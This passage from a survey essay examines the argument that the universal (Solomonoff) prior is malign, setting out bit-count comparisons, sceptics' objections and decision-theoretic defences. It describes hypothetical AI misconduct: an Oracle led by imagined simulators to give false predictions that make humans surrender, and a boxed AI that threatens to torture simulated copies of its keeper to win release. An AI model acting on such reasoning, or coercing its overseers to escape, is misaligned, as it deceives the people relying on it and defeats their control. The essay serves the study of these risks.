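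In the earlier example of the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, the program that switched to printing only ones was ten bits longer because it had to store the position of the switch. Xu argues that malign hypotheses don't need these extra bits, because the inhabitants of the simulated world choose when to start predicting falsely, and their choice follows from that world's laws and starting conditions. Christiano suspected that some civilisations would go on predicting honestly forever. If a civilisation does make a false prediction, its hypothesis loses weight when the prediction fails, so it has a reason to wait for a decision that is worth the loss.

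### Why the roundabout program can be shorter

The shortest explanation of a camera's record can go through another universe. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary programming language called python^10, in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. The rule does not apply to text inside quotation marks, and ordinary Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. A program with a thousand letters of commands therefore takes ten thousand keystrokes to type directly in python^10, but just over a thousand to type in quotation marks after "exec". Nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 will be ordinary Python programs in quotation marks. If the designers had made python^10 safer than Python, those programs would bypass the improvements.

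Xu then lists four programs that predict what a person will type next:

1. Simulate the person and the immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth.
3. Simulate our universe from the beginning.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

Each program ends by outputting what is typed on the keyboard. The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, and the program for a bigger simulation can easily be shorter. Describing the Earth directly would mean specifying the arrangement of something like 10^50 atoms, whereas a universe might begin in a very simple state and later produce the Earth. That favours the third program over the second, but the third must then pick out one keyboard from everything in the universe, which Xu expects to be very complicated. The fourth may be shorter still if the other universe is simpler than ours and its inhabitants have some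 reason to single out that keyboard.

Xu also estimates that the observations behind any important use of the prior would contain at least a megabyte of information, including that someone is using the prior and that the decision is important. Even 1,000 bytes to describe a world of simulators is very little by comparison. This supports the argument less than it appears to, because a malign hypothesis gains only if it is shorter than its rivals, and the ordinary explanation may also be much shorter than a megabyte if simple laws produced the observations. Xu admits some trouble with the order of reasoning here.

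### Counting the bits

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, set out the comparison in a reply to Wyeth, who quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the world in which somebody uses the universal prior Predictoria, and the world of the simulators Adversaria. Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that the two have the same laws of physics and may differ in their starting conditions. If K stands for the length in bits of the shortest description of something, the two hypotheses have these lengths:

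ordinary = K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start) + K(pointer to the planet)

simulated = K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The pointer specifies where in the computed world the data is. Each later term is the extra length needed once the earlier parts are in place. Adversaria's computers and its inhabitants' plans add nothing to the total, because they arise from the starting conditions and the laws.

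The following figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

| Part of the program | Ordinary hypothesis | Simulated hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer to the data | 250 bits | 230 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 630 bits |

The simulated hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2^20 to 1. If these were the only hypotheses, the agent would put its chance of being in the unsimulated world at about one in a million.

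These odds come from a 3% difference in length. If the pointer to the simulation were 270 bits long, the odds would be a million to one against the simulation. If simulators in only one in a thousand worlds like Adversaria ran such a simulation, the simulated hypothesis would grow to about 640 bits and the odds in its favour would fall to about 1,000 to 1. Nobody can work out the real lengths to within 20 bits, and a change of programming language could alter them by more than that. Christiano agreed with a critic that the conclusion depends entirely on these constants.

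Wei Dai supposes that one simulation has about the same weight as the original, and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations in parallel. Together they outweigh the original by a trillion to one, as much as a single simulation would if its description were 40 bits shorter than the original's. To simplify the comparison, he imagines each simulation as a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. He also needs worlds like Adversaria to have, in total, not much less weight than worlds like Predictoria. In effect, he assumes that a civilisation that reaches our stage is fairly likely to build and use such simulations. If many choose not to, the large number of simulations that the others run can make up for it.

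Under the universal prior, adding copies can increase the weight of the simulation hypothesis only up to a limit, because the weights of all the pointers into one world add up to at most one. If there are enough simulations, the pointers to them must get longer, which gives each one less weight. With the figures in the table, even simulators who controlled every place in Adversaria that a pointer could pick out would gain no more than 250 bits over the ordinary hypothesis. How much of the easily described part of their world the simulators control is therefore a more useful measure than the number of copies. This fits Christiano's observation that copies cannot push a predictor's weight below its starting value.

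Wei Dai also considers what happens after the simulators interfere. Nothing unusual occurs in Predictoria, so the agent there can reject every simulation in which something did. But the simulators can let a simulation run for a while after interfering, then stop it and use the same computers for a new one that matches Predictoria's history up to that point. According to Dai, the combined weight of the simulations does not fall as Predictoria's uneventful history gets longer. Wyeth thinks it does fall eventually, though perhaps only after many years.

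### What the ordinary explanation leaves out

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, traces the simulators' advantage to what Wei Dai calls the pointer. It is more generally called a bridge rule, and she discusses it in her interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent that uses the universal prior has hypotheses only about the stream of its own observations. Kosoy calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. This agent could not use a complete physics of the universe to predict its next observation without a bridge rule that specifies which physical events are its inputs. The rule has to single out a planet, a device on that planet and a start time, and define how the device's states correspond to bits.

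A hypothesis that includes simulators can take fewer bits to locate the agent's data, because the simulators have already done some of the selecting. Suppose that only one planet in a million has decision-makers, and that the simulators reproduce only such planets. Picking out one planet from a million takes 20 bits, but a program that reads off what the simulators reproduced does not need those bits. That saving would be enough to produce the difference in the table.

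Wyeth considers whether the ordinary program could also search its universe for a planet with intelligent life, and points out that it would need a definition of intelligence. The simulated hypothesis gets that definition from the inhabitants of Adversaria without using extra bits. But if Adversaria's laws of physics differ from ours, the simulated hypothesis must include them. The comparison then depends on whether those laws take more bits than the part of the bridge rule they replace. Wyeth isn't sure whether they do, but doubts that the simulated hypothesis could be much simpler than the ordinary program.

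Wyeth had resisted the whole argument until a conversation with the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, who explained the advantage slightly differently. He said that Solomonoff induction (prediction with the universal prior) does not include the assumption that it runs on a computer. People know that whatever reasons about the universe is part of it, so we are not surprised that our observations come through a brain on a habitable planet. The universal prior lacks this knowledge, so in an example of Kosoy's that Wyeth repeats, the observations could just as well have come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. Data from a robot's camera therefore look like a remarkable coincidence, which a world whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers could explain.

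Wyeth compares this with the reasoning of a dualist, someone who believes that mind and matter are separate. The dualist thinks he could easily have been a rock, concludes that a thinking creator must have wanted him to exist, and begins to ask what the creator wants from him. His surprise at not being a rock is misplaced, since rocks do not wonder what they might have been, and the rest of his reasoning depends on that surprise. Wyeth thinks the universal prior involves a similar mistake, and that a simulator might be able to exploit it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove this mistake with a theory in which the agent can locate itself in the physical world.

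Even with that mistake in place, the argument makes many demands on Adversaria, and Wyeth lists them:

- Its laws must be simple, and it must have enough computing power for the simulations.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program contained a ready-made description of intelligence, the ordinary hypothesis could use the same description to find its own planet.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.
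- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds that they can never touch.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators, who could be difficult for them to predict.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, because the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include a complex world. The agent there must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

### How much of this depends on the universal prior?

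The argument would have little practical interest if it applied only to true Solomonoff induction, which no one will ever run. Kosoy thinks it needs only three things to be true of the agent. The agent must have a bias towards simple explanations. Its hypotheses must be about its own actions and observations, which means they need bridge rules. And it must be able to reason well enough about which universes are simple, what sort of civilisations they produce and what those civilisations would want to simulate. Kosoy calls the study of these questions metacosmology. The agent does not have to simulate these universes in detail, since rough statistics may be enough.

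She illustrates this with a story about seven wizards who summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. It arrives with no memories and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the world's physics and finds nothing there to suggest a simulation. But it can't see why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. From metacosmology it learns that many civilisations in simple universes would want to simulate this being at this moment. It decides that the simulators are the ones who really summoned it, and prepares to carry out their wishes. A milkmaid who studied the same question would find the conclusion less convincing, because simulators have little reason to deceive a milkmaid.

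Kosoy expects any powerful learning system to have some bias towards simplicity, so she thinks the problem could also affect neural networks. She also includes systems with a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. These are predictions from theory, and her second condition is the hardest to be sure of in a real system. The training data of a network trained on human writing will include much about minds that depend on brains and computers, so the network might not treat running on a machine as unlikely.

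*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives a version that does not use program length. In its example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only makes predictions and always tries to get them right. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely it is that, ten years from now, their President will approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, they would win the war and the President would be pleased.

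The Oracle, however, knows Bostrom's simulation argument. It reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations would take little compute, and that there could be millions of simulated decisions for each real one of this importance. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators probably want to influence real Oracles that reason this way. From its knowledge of how civilisations develop, it judges that the aliens' values are more common than human ones, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They can therefore arrange for a simulated Oracle to see a disappointed President ten years later if it recommends war, and a satisfied one if it recommends surrender. The Oracle predicts that the President will approve of surrender, and the humans give up the territory.

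Like Christiano's imitator, the Oracle has no interest in rewards and is trying only to be accurate. Matolcsi's argument works if three conditions hold:

1. The Oracle predicts what it will observe, and people act on its predictions without allowing for the possibility that it thinks it is simulated.
2. It believes that simulated Oracles in its position greatly outnumber real ones, and it sets its own chance of being simulated by their numbers.
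3. It can guess the simulators' aims well enough to tell which answer they would reward.

The second condition depends on the disputed question of how to count copies. If the Oracle gives extra weight to worlds with more instances of itself, a small chance that anybody runs such simulations is enough to meet the condition. Otherwise, the Oracle must think it quite probable that somebody runs them. A follower of Weatherson, who rejects dividing probability evenly among copies, could reject the condition. That would not help against Christiano's argument, which derives its probabilities from the lengths of programs rather than from an even division.

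Matolcsi adds a scene in which a farmer, whose planet now belongs to the aliens, protests, asking the Oracle why simulators who wanted only to influence an Oracle would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the Oracle has just heard. The farmer and the Oracle can each reason correctly from what they know and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation, for the same reason that the milkmaid and the summoned being do. Matolcsi considers this gap less serious than a second fault in the procedure, which is that the humans asked for a probability and ignored how much more the decision matters if it is real.

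The universal prior becomes relevant again if the Oracle believes that the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle cannot say which are more numerous and needs another way to weight them. One proposal is to weight each by how simply a program can describe its universe and its place within that universe. Matolcsi takes the universal prior to do this. Simulators who expect an Oracle to reason this way may do as well with one simulation as with millions, if their universe is simple and they put the simulation somewhere easy to describe.

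## The case that the threat is mistaken or small

Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematics of AIXI, sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument that the universal prior is malign, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Most of the sceptics' objections are to the argument from program length, though several would also count against the simpler arguments about numbers of copies.

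### Is an accurate belief an attack?

Wyeth used to think that a reasoner with a sound prior had no reason to defend itself against its own beliefs. A civilisation in Adversaria can influence the probabilities of a predictor in Predictoria only because it might be producing the predictor's data. If it is, the predictor really is in a simulation, and expecting interference is an ordinary forecast. Wyeth also thought the forecast would carry little weight, because it adds a second world that, until somebody interferes, seems to explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't.

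Wyeth changed his mind when Sam Eisenstat persuaded him that the universal prior has a real gap, because it does not assume that it runs on a computer. The invented table of program lengths shows how much this can matter. Suppose one planet in a million has decision-makers, and the prior assumed that its data came from one of them. The ordinary hypothesis would then be 20 bits shorter. The simulated hypothesis would stay the same length, because the simulators had already selected for such planets, so odds of a million to one in its favour would become even. The predictor's confidence therefore came from the gap in its prior. Wyeth now thinks he should have asked at once, as a security engineer would, whether somebody could exploit the gap.

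A commenter on Wyeth's post extended the point to other priors, arguing that if a prior gives some world ten or a hundred times the weight it deserves, the inhabitants of that world can exploit anyone who uses the prior. Wyeth agreed that priors other than the universal prior could have this fault. He replied that simulators would still face the same practical obstacles, and that a designer who knows a prior overweights simulations can presumably choose a different one.

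The objection therefore works only for an agent whose prior has no such gap, and AIXI's prior has one. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the probability of being simulated would not protect the unsimulated world from the one instance that wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

### What learning can correct

Solomonoff's method has a guarantee that seems to rule out lasting influence. The guarantee is about *log-loss*, which scores a predictor by the probability p it gave to what then happened. The predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses one bit if p was one half and about 20 bits if p was one in a million.

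Let μ be the process that really generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of its shortest description. The universal prior M is a weighted sum in which μ has a weight of at least 2^−K(μ). So for any stretch of data x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

log₂(1/M(x)) − log₂(1/μ(x)) ≤ K(μ).

Losses add up across predictions, so the left-hand side is how much worse M has done in total than a predictor that knew μ from the start. The expected total can't exceed K(μ) either, however many predictions M makes.

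The ordinary hypothesis in the invented table was 650 bits long. If it is true, the predictor can at most 32 times give the truth a chance of only one in a million, because each such mistake uses up 20 of those bits. In the long run, simulators who want to keep any weight must predict as well as the true process does, which leaves them no freedom to influence anyone. A designer could therefore show the system a great deal of data before asking it anything important, but nobody can compute K(μ), so the designer would never know when the system had seen enough.

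The guarantee limits how many mistakes the predictor makes but not when it makes them. Malign hypotheses could still do harm if they can recognise important decisions and people can't check the predictions in time. A program that predicts perfectly for a century and then makes one deliberately false prediction still has an excellent average record. If that prediction persuades people to do something irreversible, reducing the program's weight afterwards won't undo the harm.

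In 2025, a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that the guarantee does not need an uncomputable prior. The predictor can be an equally weighted mixture of every program up to some fixed length, with each program stopped after a fixed number of steps. Any predictor that fits within those limits and has a description of K bits will then beat the mixture by no more than about K bits in total. Another commenter replied that malign programs can also stay well within that bound, because they can choose when to err. They can also make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to take. In Matolcsi's story of the Oracle, the humans surrender, so they never find out whether its prediction about going to war was right.

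The guarantee is even weaker for a system that acts. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that Solomonoff's method is an ideal for predicting sequences generated by a computable process. A world whose future depends on the output of an uncomputable predictor may not be such a process. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove which of AIXI's supposed failures really occur when it is part of the world it acts in.

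An acting agent can also avoid the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or adversarial choice of programming language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Suppose the language gives a very short description to a world in which pressing any button but the left one ends all future reward. An agent that starts out believing in this world will always press the left button and never learn that the others are harmless. It still learns to predict what happens when it presses the left button. Its designers might correct its beliefs about the other buttons by giving it a record of somebody pressing them.

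Wyeth mentions a similar difference between promises and threats. An agent that obeys simulators for a reward finds out it was wrong when no reward arrives, but one that obeys because of a threat may never find out, since the simulators would carry out the threat only if it disobeyed. The commenter he was answering added that the agent may discover even a broken promise too late, for example after it has handed over all its power.

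Learning seems to rule out simulators who steer a pure predictor year after year, but not a single well-timed lie. Whether such a lie is a serious danger depends on how often people make irreversible decisions based on predictions they can't check.

### Could simulators model the predictor?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in an August 2024 post, which is listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of this debate on the forum LessWrong. Christiano and Xu describe simulators who search other worlds for people using the universal prior. But the simulators live in a computable world and the universal prior is uncomputable, so they can't use it themselves or exactly simulate anyone who does. The people they find must be using some computable substitute, and nobody had explained how influence over the substitute would give the simulators influence over the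 universal prior, or vice versa.

Trying to simulate the substitute leads to a loop. The substitute is only worth attacking if it gives weight to the program that computes the simulators' own world. So the simulators are running a world that contains a predictor, which runs a copy of the simulators' world, which contains another such predictor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, because the computers also have to simulate galaxies that have nothing to do with the prediction. If a year in the inner copy takes ten years to compute, then after ten billion years of the simulators' history the copy has reached year one billion at most. The simulators therefore see which of their actions the predictor reads only long after they have taken it.

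The simulators could try to guess where the predictor will look next, but nostalgebraist also argues that people who need answers choose methods that favour fast programs. A program that computes an entire universe to predict one camera is short but extremely slow, so a practical method would give it hardly any weight. The simulators therefore have no influence over the practical methods they can understand, only over the universal prior, where they can't work out what to do with it.

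Defenders replied that the simulators don't need to run the predictor, because they can often answer the same question with less computation. One defender gave the example of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust, and can exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government to practise on. A chess program uses a similar shortcut when it looks a few moves ahead and then models both players as moving at random.

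Metacosmology, the study of what civilisations arise in simple universes and what they want, would supply a calculation of this kind. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* also includes their resources in the study, and proposes using the results to assign probabilities to specific simulation hypotheses. Nobody has done the calculation for even one set of physical laws, but it would not require the simulators to catch up with a copy of themselves.

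nostalgebraist doubted that one could treat the approximation as a small error. In some physical problems, a tiny effect changes the whole answer. The thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost none of the surrounding space, but an engineer who ignores it will be badly wrong about the flight. Predictors that approximate one another, level within level, might behave like this too.

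Another participant suggested that if the simulators' message depends on a forecast of that same message, the only stable forecast might be random noise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only stable strategy is to choose at random. But a different game could have 2^100 possible moves and only two stable ones, so knowing the game would provide 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the move. It is unclear which kind of game the simulators would be playing, and nobody in the exchange had a mathematical model that could settle the question.

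In an earlier exchange, Christiano conceded that in some cases nothing may predict the data as well as an exact simulation of history, which could take a great deal of computation. If simulators can't run one, the universal prior might be harmless given enough real data. He thought this would not reassure anyone whose AI merely reasons about the prior, because the AI couldn't tell a historically exact simulation from a good imitation.

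The discussion with nostalgebraist ended close to agreement on a different model, in which the predictors and simulators are all computable reasoners trying to work out where they are. Each would be worse off if everyone manipulated everyone else, and manipulation uses resources, so perhaps none would do it. A simulator then has a reason to attack only if some predictors are more naive than it is. The objection weakens the version of the argument in which simulators search through worlds by brute force. It has much less force against one in which both sides rely on rough statistics, though that version can't support precise claims about who outweighs whom.

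### Do malign programs hold most of the weight?

One critic of Christiano's post accepted that simulators might have unlimited computing power but argued that they wouldn't know how to use it. The universal prior scores a program by what it writes on an output tape. The tape doesn't affect the world inside the program, so simulators living in that world can't see what they are writing. For every program that writes a 1 when it is in a particular internal state, another of the same length writes a 0 instead.

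Suppose the inhabitants know that their world runs on a machine with ten internal states, two working tapes and an input tape, with each tape showing a 0 or a 1. There are 80 combinations of state and symbols. In each, the machine might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which gives 3^80 possible output rules. Picking out the right one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't help because the inhabitants have no evidence to reason from.

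Christiano answered that a camera faces the same difficulty. None of those 3^80 rules reads a camera's data off a hard disk, so the ordinary hypothesis must add many states to the machine as well. The inhabitants can succeed without identifying the true rule, as long as more of the possible rules pick up their message than pick up the camera's data. They can send the message in many ways at once, whereas whoever built the camera wasn't trying to make its data easy to read.

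He also thought that the simulators' programs could outweigh the ordinary hypothesis by enough that the simulators could be careless. If the programs have 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, they have 99.9% of the total weight. If the simulators make the attempt in only half of their worlds, the programs still have 99.8%.

The critic then suggested a harmless rival. A program could search possible worlds for data that somebody is using in an important decision, and simply print those data. It would get the same benefit from the anthropic update as the simulators do, but it would have no inhabitants and no reason to lie. Christiano thought such a program would be long, because it has to contain a description of the prior itself. The critic thought the simulators' program would have similar overheads, and put rough figures on both:

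| What the program must specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| A world in which a civilisation arises | 18 |
| A machine that has not yet begun its output | 18 |
| A civilisation that guesses correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| A decision to reproduce other people's important data | 15 |
| A decision to make a false prediction eventually | 5 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 |
| Total for the harmless rival | 30 |

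These figures favour the rival by 66 bits, or more than 70 billion billion to one. The critic was far from sure of them, and gave only an even chance that another hour's thought would leave the estimate for the 40-bit entry between 18 and 150 bits.

Christiano objected that if the rival may search through worlds for important decisions, the malign side should be allowed a program that searches for messages that civilisations have left for it. He thought messages designed to be found would be easier to specify than important decisions. He also said the critic's two entries for the civilisation's decisions imply that only one in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The critic agreed that a search program would save many bits, and guessed that the two search programs were within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length. That difference is much smaller than 66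 bits, and much smaller than the uncertainty in either total.

Charlie Steiner tried a similar calculation in 2022. He started out believing that malign programs could not dominate, because whichever programming language one picks, the few simple worlds able to interfere would face a far larger number of complicated targets. The anthropic update is the obvious answer to this, since simulators can ignore the worlds where nobody is making an important decision with the prior. After estimating the program lengths, Steiner came down on the other side, with about 85% confidence. He allowed that a clever way of writing the laws of physics from an observer's point of view might reverse the result. His title, as *Malign Prior Arguments* lists it, is *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

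When small changes in the method can reverse the answer, the calculation can't establish which programs hold most of the weight. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown that malign programs do, but to show the opposite, the critic would need the estimate of 30 bits for the harmless rival to be about right, and nobody has written that program either.

### What both worlds must be like

Wyeth's requirements for Adversaria and Predictoria suggest another way to reach a low estimate. Adversaria's laws must be simple, but the program length already accounts for that. It must also have early life, plenty of computing power and inhabitants who care about worlds they can never reach. If each of these three features occurs independently in one simple world in a hundred, one in a million has them all. That adds about 20 bits to the simulated hypothesis, which equals its lead in the invented table.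 Wyeth concludes that even if Adversaria meets every requirement, it doesn't start far ahead of the alternatives.

Simulators who wanted different things might also interfere with one another. They would find it hard to coordinate, because none of their worlds can contain a device that computes the universal prior. A commenter argued that the predictor learns nothing about the simulators' values from being in a simulation, since a collection of every possible world includes simulators with every possible set of values. Wyeth thought this went too far. If there were only one world like Adversaria, the predictor could work out its values, and if there were many, their values might still be similar enough to influence the predictor in the same direction.

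Another commenter asked whether Predictoria might have its own Adversaria in its future. A civilisation's descendants could use the records of what their ancestors showed the predictor. They would not need a second set of physical laws or luck in evolving intelligent life, which removes several items from Wyeth's list. But their program has to point to a later time in history, and they must still want to influence an ancestor whose decisions have already been made.

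Wyeth gives a separate reason to expect the fear of interference to fade. Simulators interfere at pivotal moments, which he takes to be moments with short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited. If seconds are numbered from some starting date, at most 2,047 of them can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. This limit is the same for a year, which has more than 31 million seconds, as for a thousand years, which have more than 31 billion. As uneventful time passes, the predictor should learn that it is not in the kind of simulation where somebody interferes.

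However, this happens very slowly. It takes about 25 bits to pick out an arbitrary second from one year and about 35 bits to pick one from a thousand years, so the penalty for naming a moment grows by only ten bits. Wyeth accepts that the fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, particularly around important moments. Wei Dai's simulators, who keep restarting from Predictoria's latest uneventful history, would make this influence last longer. The counting argument shows that nearly all moments are safe, but it is least reassuring about the few pivotal moments that the original argument was about.

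### A prior that nobody can compute

The universal prior cannot be computed, so sceptics say the threat may not carry over to anything people can build. Defenders of the prior respond to its uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. They also respond to the complaint that it depends on the choice of programming language by saying that different versions come to agree as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always come to agree. This is a problem for both sides of the present dispute, since neither the program lengths that favour the simulators nor the guarantee that limits their influence automatically applies to a system that only approximates the prior.

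Time limits also force a computable predictor to exclude slow programs, and a program that computes our universe particle by particle is far too slow. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that this would usually rule out the true physics of the world. It would rule out Adversaria's physics for the same reason. The predictor is left with shortcuts, such as rules of thumb and approximate models.

The commenter worried that one of these shortcuts might be a second, better predictor inside the first, with its own goals. In a complicated world, a general method of learning can be much shorter than a description of the world, so a search for short programs might find the method first. The person who proposed the time-limited predictor doubted this, because a program containing a general learner that must then find the right model will almost never be the shortest way to run that model. They did not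 resolve the disagreement. The worry applies whether or not any distant civilisation exists.

A system might also take simulators seriously without running a program that contains them. Matolcsi says Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi's Oracle reached its conclusion without measuring any programs, and Kosoy's conditions are similarly broad. On this view, theorists use the universal prior because assuming unlimited computing power makes the analysis easier, but this choice misleadingly makes the problem look peculiar to Solomonoff's method.

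Sceptics reply that considering simulators is very different from obeying them. The formal argument is about a system with a fixed prior that works out where it probably is and acts on the answer without question. Today's training methods don't seem to produce systems with a component like that. One commenter on Wyeth's post expected the first superintelligent systems to reason loosely, as people do, and to ignore simulators' schemes for the same reasons people do. The commenter also expected these systems to have time to think of every objection humans have raised before adopting any exact theory of belief and choice.

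That forecast is plausible, but it depends on how training shapes a system's judgement, and no theorem guarantees it. The uncomputability objection does show that odds such as a million to one, calculated from imaginary program lengths, have almost no bearing on a system that somebody could build. A capable predictor could still reason its way into the Oracle's position using only what it has read. The designers' best protection may be that this reasoning is a poor use of a predictor's time. Nearly all the questions people ask have answers that depend on the visible world, and considering who might be simulating it does not help a system answer them correctly.

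## The case for acting as if one is not simulated

An AI system that has concluded it is almost certainly in a simulation may still have good reason to behave as if it were not. Its decision depends on both how likely it is to be simulated and how much its choice would matter in each case, and the original instance usually affects far more than any copy does.

### Weighing by stakes

The water system in the opening case put its chance of being the original at one in a thousand. Suppose that the simulators' reward is worth 1 to a copy that opens the sluice, and that flooding a real neighbourhood costs 1,000,000 in the same units. The system multiplies each figure by its probability:

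| The system is | Probability | Result of opening the sluice | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 0.999 | Gain of 1 | Gain of about 1 |
| The original | 0.001 | Loss of 1,000,000 | Loss of 1,000 |

The system is still 99.9% sure that it is a copy, but it keeps the sluice shut because the expected loss is about 1,000 times the expected gain.

If c is the system's credence that it is simulated, it should act as if it is not simulated as long as the stakes outside the simulation exceed the stakes inside by a factor of more than c/(1 − c). That factor is 999 at a credence of 99.9%, and 99,999 at 99.999%, the figure in Christiano's strong regime. A million-to-one difference in stakes is well above both thresholds, but only just above the threshold of 999,999 at a credence of 99.9999%.

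Simulators who understand this arithmetic can offer a larger reward. If the reward is worth 10,000, the expected gain from opening the sluice is 0.999 × 10,000, or 9,990. This exceeds the expected loss of 1,000, so the system opens the sluice. Any reward above about 1,001 would be enough.

Whether simulators can make such an offer depends on what the system values. If it cares only about the people in one real city, nothing that happens to a copy matters to it, so simulators have no reward to offer. If it cares about human welfare wherever it occurs, simulators with enough resources can promise to look after ten thousand cities of their own. Most people would want an AI to have this broader concern for others, but it makes the AI easier to bribe. One forum participant defended the narrower attitude for humans as well. On this view, an exact simulation of a person can be as irrelevant to that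 person's decisions as a very large written number that happens to encode their mind.

A causal decision theorist would make the same calculation, so this reasoning doesn't require an unusual theory of choice. Simulators can influence such an agent by offering it a large enough reward, even though the agent never tries to influence anyone acausally.

### One policy for every instance

Updateless decision theory takes a different approach, motivated by cases like counterfactual mugging, which *The Hour I First Believed* explains. A being whose predictions are always right tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $5. If it lands tails, the being gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now just loses you $5. An updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth half of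 $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50.

The water system can choose a policy in the same way, for all 1,000 of its instances at once. With a reward of 1 per copy, a policy of opening the sluice gains 999 across the copies and loses 1,000,000 outside the simulations. With a reward of 10,000, it gains 9,990,000 and loses 1,000,000. These figures are a thousand times the earlier ones and lead to the same decisions, so being updateless doesn't by itself protect the system from a simulator that offers a large enough reward.

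If the simulators can predict what the original will do, they have no reason to run copies of an agent that is certain to refuse. Such an agent therefore has less reason to think it is simulated. By contrast, Christiano's imitator grew more suspicious that it was simulated because it was ready to comply.

The refusal has to be very reliable. In the earlier example of a distant superintelligence, each attempt took resources worth a billionth of what the simulator stood to gain. An agent that gives in once in a hundred million attempts is therefore still worth attacking. To make attacks not worthwhile, it would have to give in less than once in a billion attempts.

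An agent that refuses everything can also lose a lot. When the reward is worth 10,000 to each copy, the agent gives up a net gain of 8,990,000 by its own reckoning. Its designers would be glad that it refused, because they care about the neighbourhood and not about the copies' rewards, but the agent has no reason of its own to refuse. Refusing a threat loses the agent nothing if its policy of refusal stops anyone from making the threat. The argument for refusal is therefore much stronger for threats than for bribes.

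### A boxed AI that threatens its keeper

In 2010, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a threat of this kind. A superintelligent AI is confined to a computer and can communicate only by text. Its keeper, Dave, can release it but has decided not to. As he is about to leave, the AI says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. It will torture every copy that also refuses, for a thousand subjective years each. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. Armstrong also describes a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, so he can't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

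*The Hour I First Believed* calls this "simulation capture" and illustrates it with a million simulated copies and one original. It predicts that all of them, including the original, will want to do what the AI says.

Weighing by stakes gives Dave only partial protection. Suppose that the AI would kill all eight billion people on Earth if he released it, and that he considers a thousand years of torture as bad as a thousand deaths. If there are a million copies, a policy of refusing leads to torture as bad as a billion deaths, while a policy of releasing the AI leads to eight billion deaths, so Dave should refuse. If there are ten million copies, the torture is as bad as ten billion deaths, and by the same reasoning he should release the AI. If Dave believes the AI, it can therefore get him to release it by running more copies.

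The essay also considers the possibility that two identical copies of a mind are one consciousness in two places. One reader objected that creating a person's perfect replica on the Moon would then immediately make the person on Earth half as conscious. Dave doesn't need to settle this, because if he is in all million and one places at once, he should add up the results of his decision in all of them, which is the sum he has just done.

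Most readers of Armstrong's story preferred to switch the AI off. They reasoned that an AI able to copy Dave accurately could also predict that he would destroy it for threatening him, and so would never make the threat. Several added that once Dave has refused, the AI gains nothing by torturing anyone and would do better to use its computing power on another plan. Others doubted that the AI could learn enough about Dave through a text terminal to copy him.

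One reader noticed a weakness in this defence. An AI that can run millions of accurate copies of Dave can use them to predict that he will refuse, but it can also try a different argument on each copy until one works. Some argument would probably work on a human keeper, and he can't rewrite his own mind to prevent that.

Another difficulty is that the AI might have committed in advance to carrying out its threats whatever policy its victims adopt, in which case the torture happens even if Dave refuses. Each side would like to commit first and have the other know it. Dave could decline to look at any proof of the AI's commitment, but the AI could have committed to punishing people who decline to look. Readers of the story did not agree on where this sequence of commitments would end.

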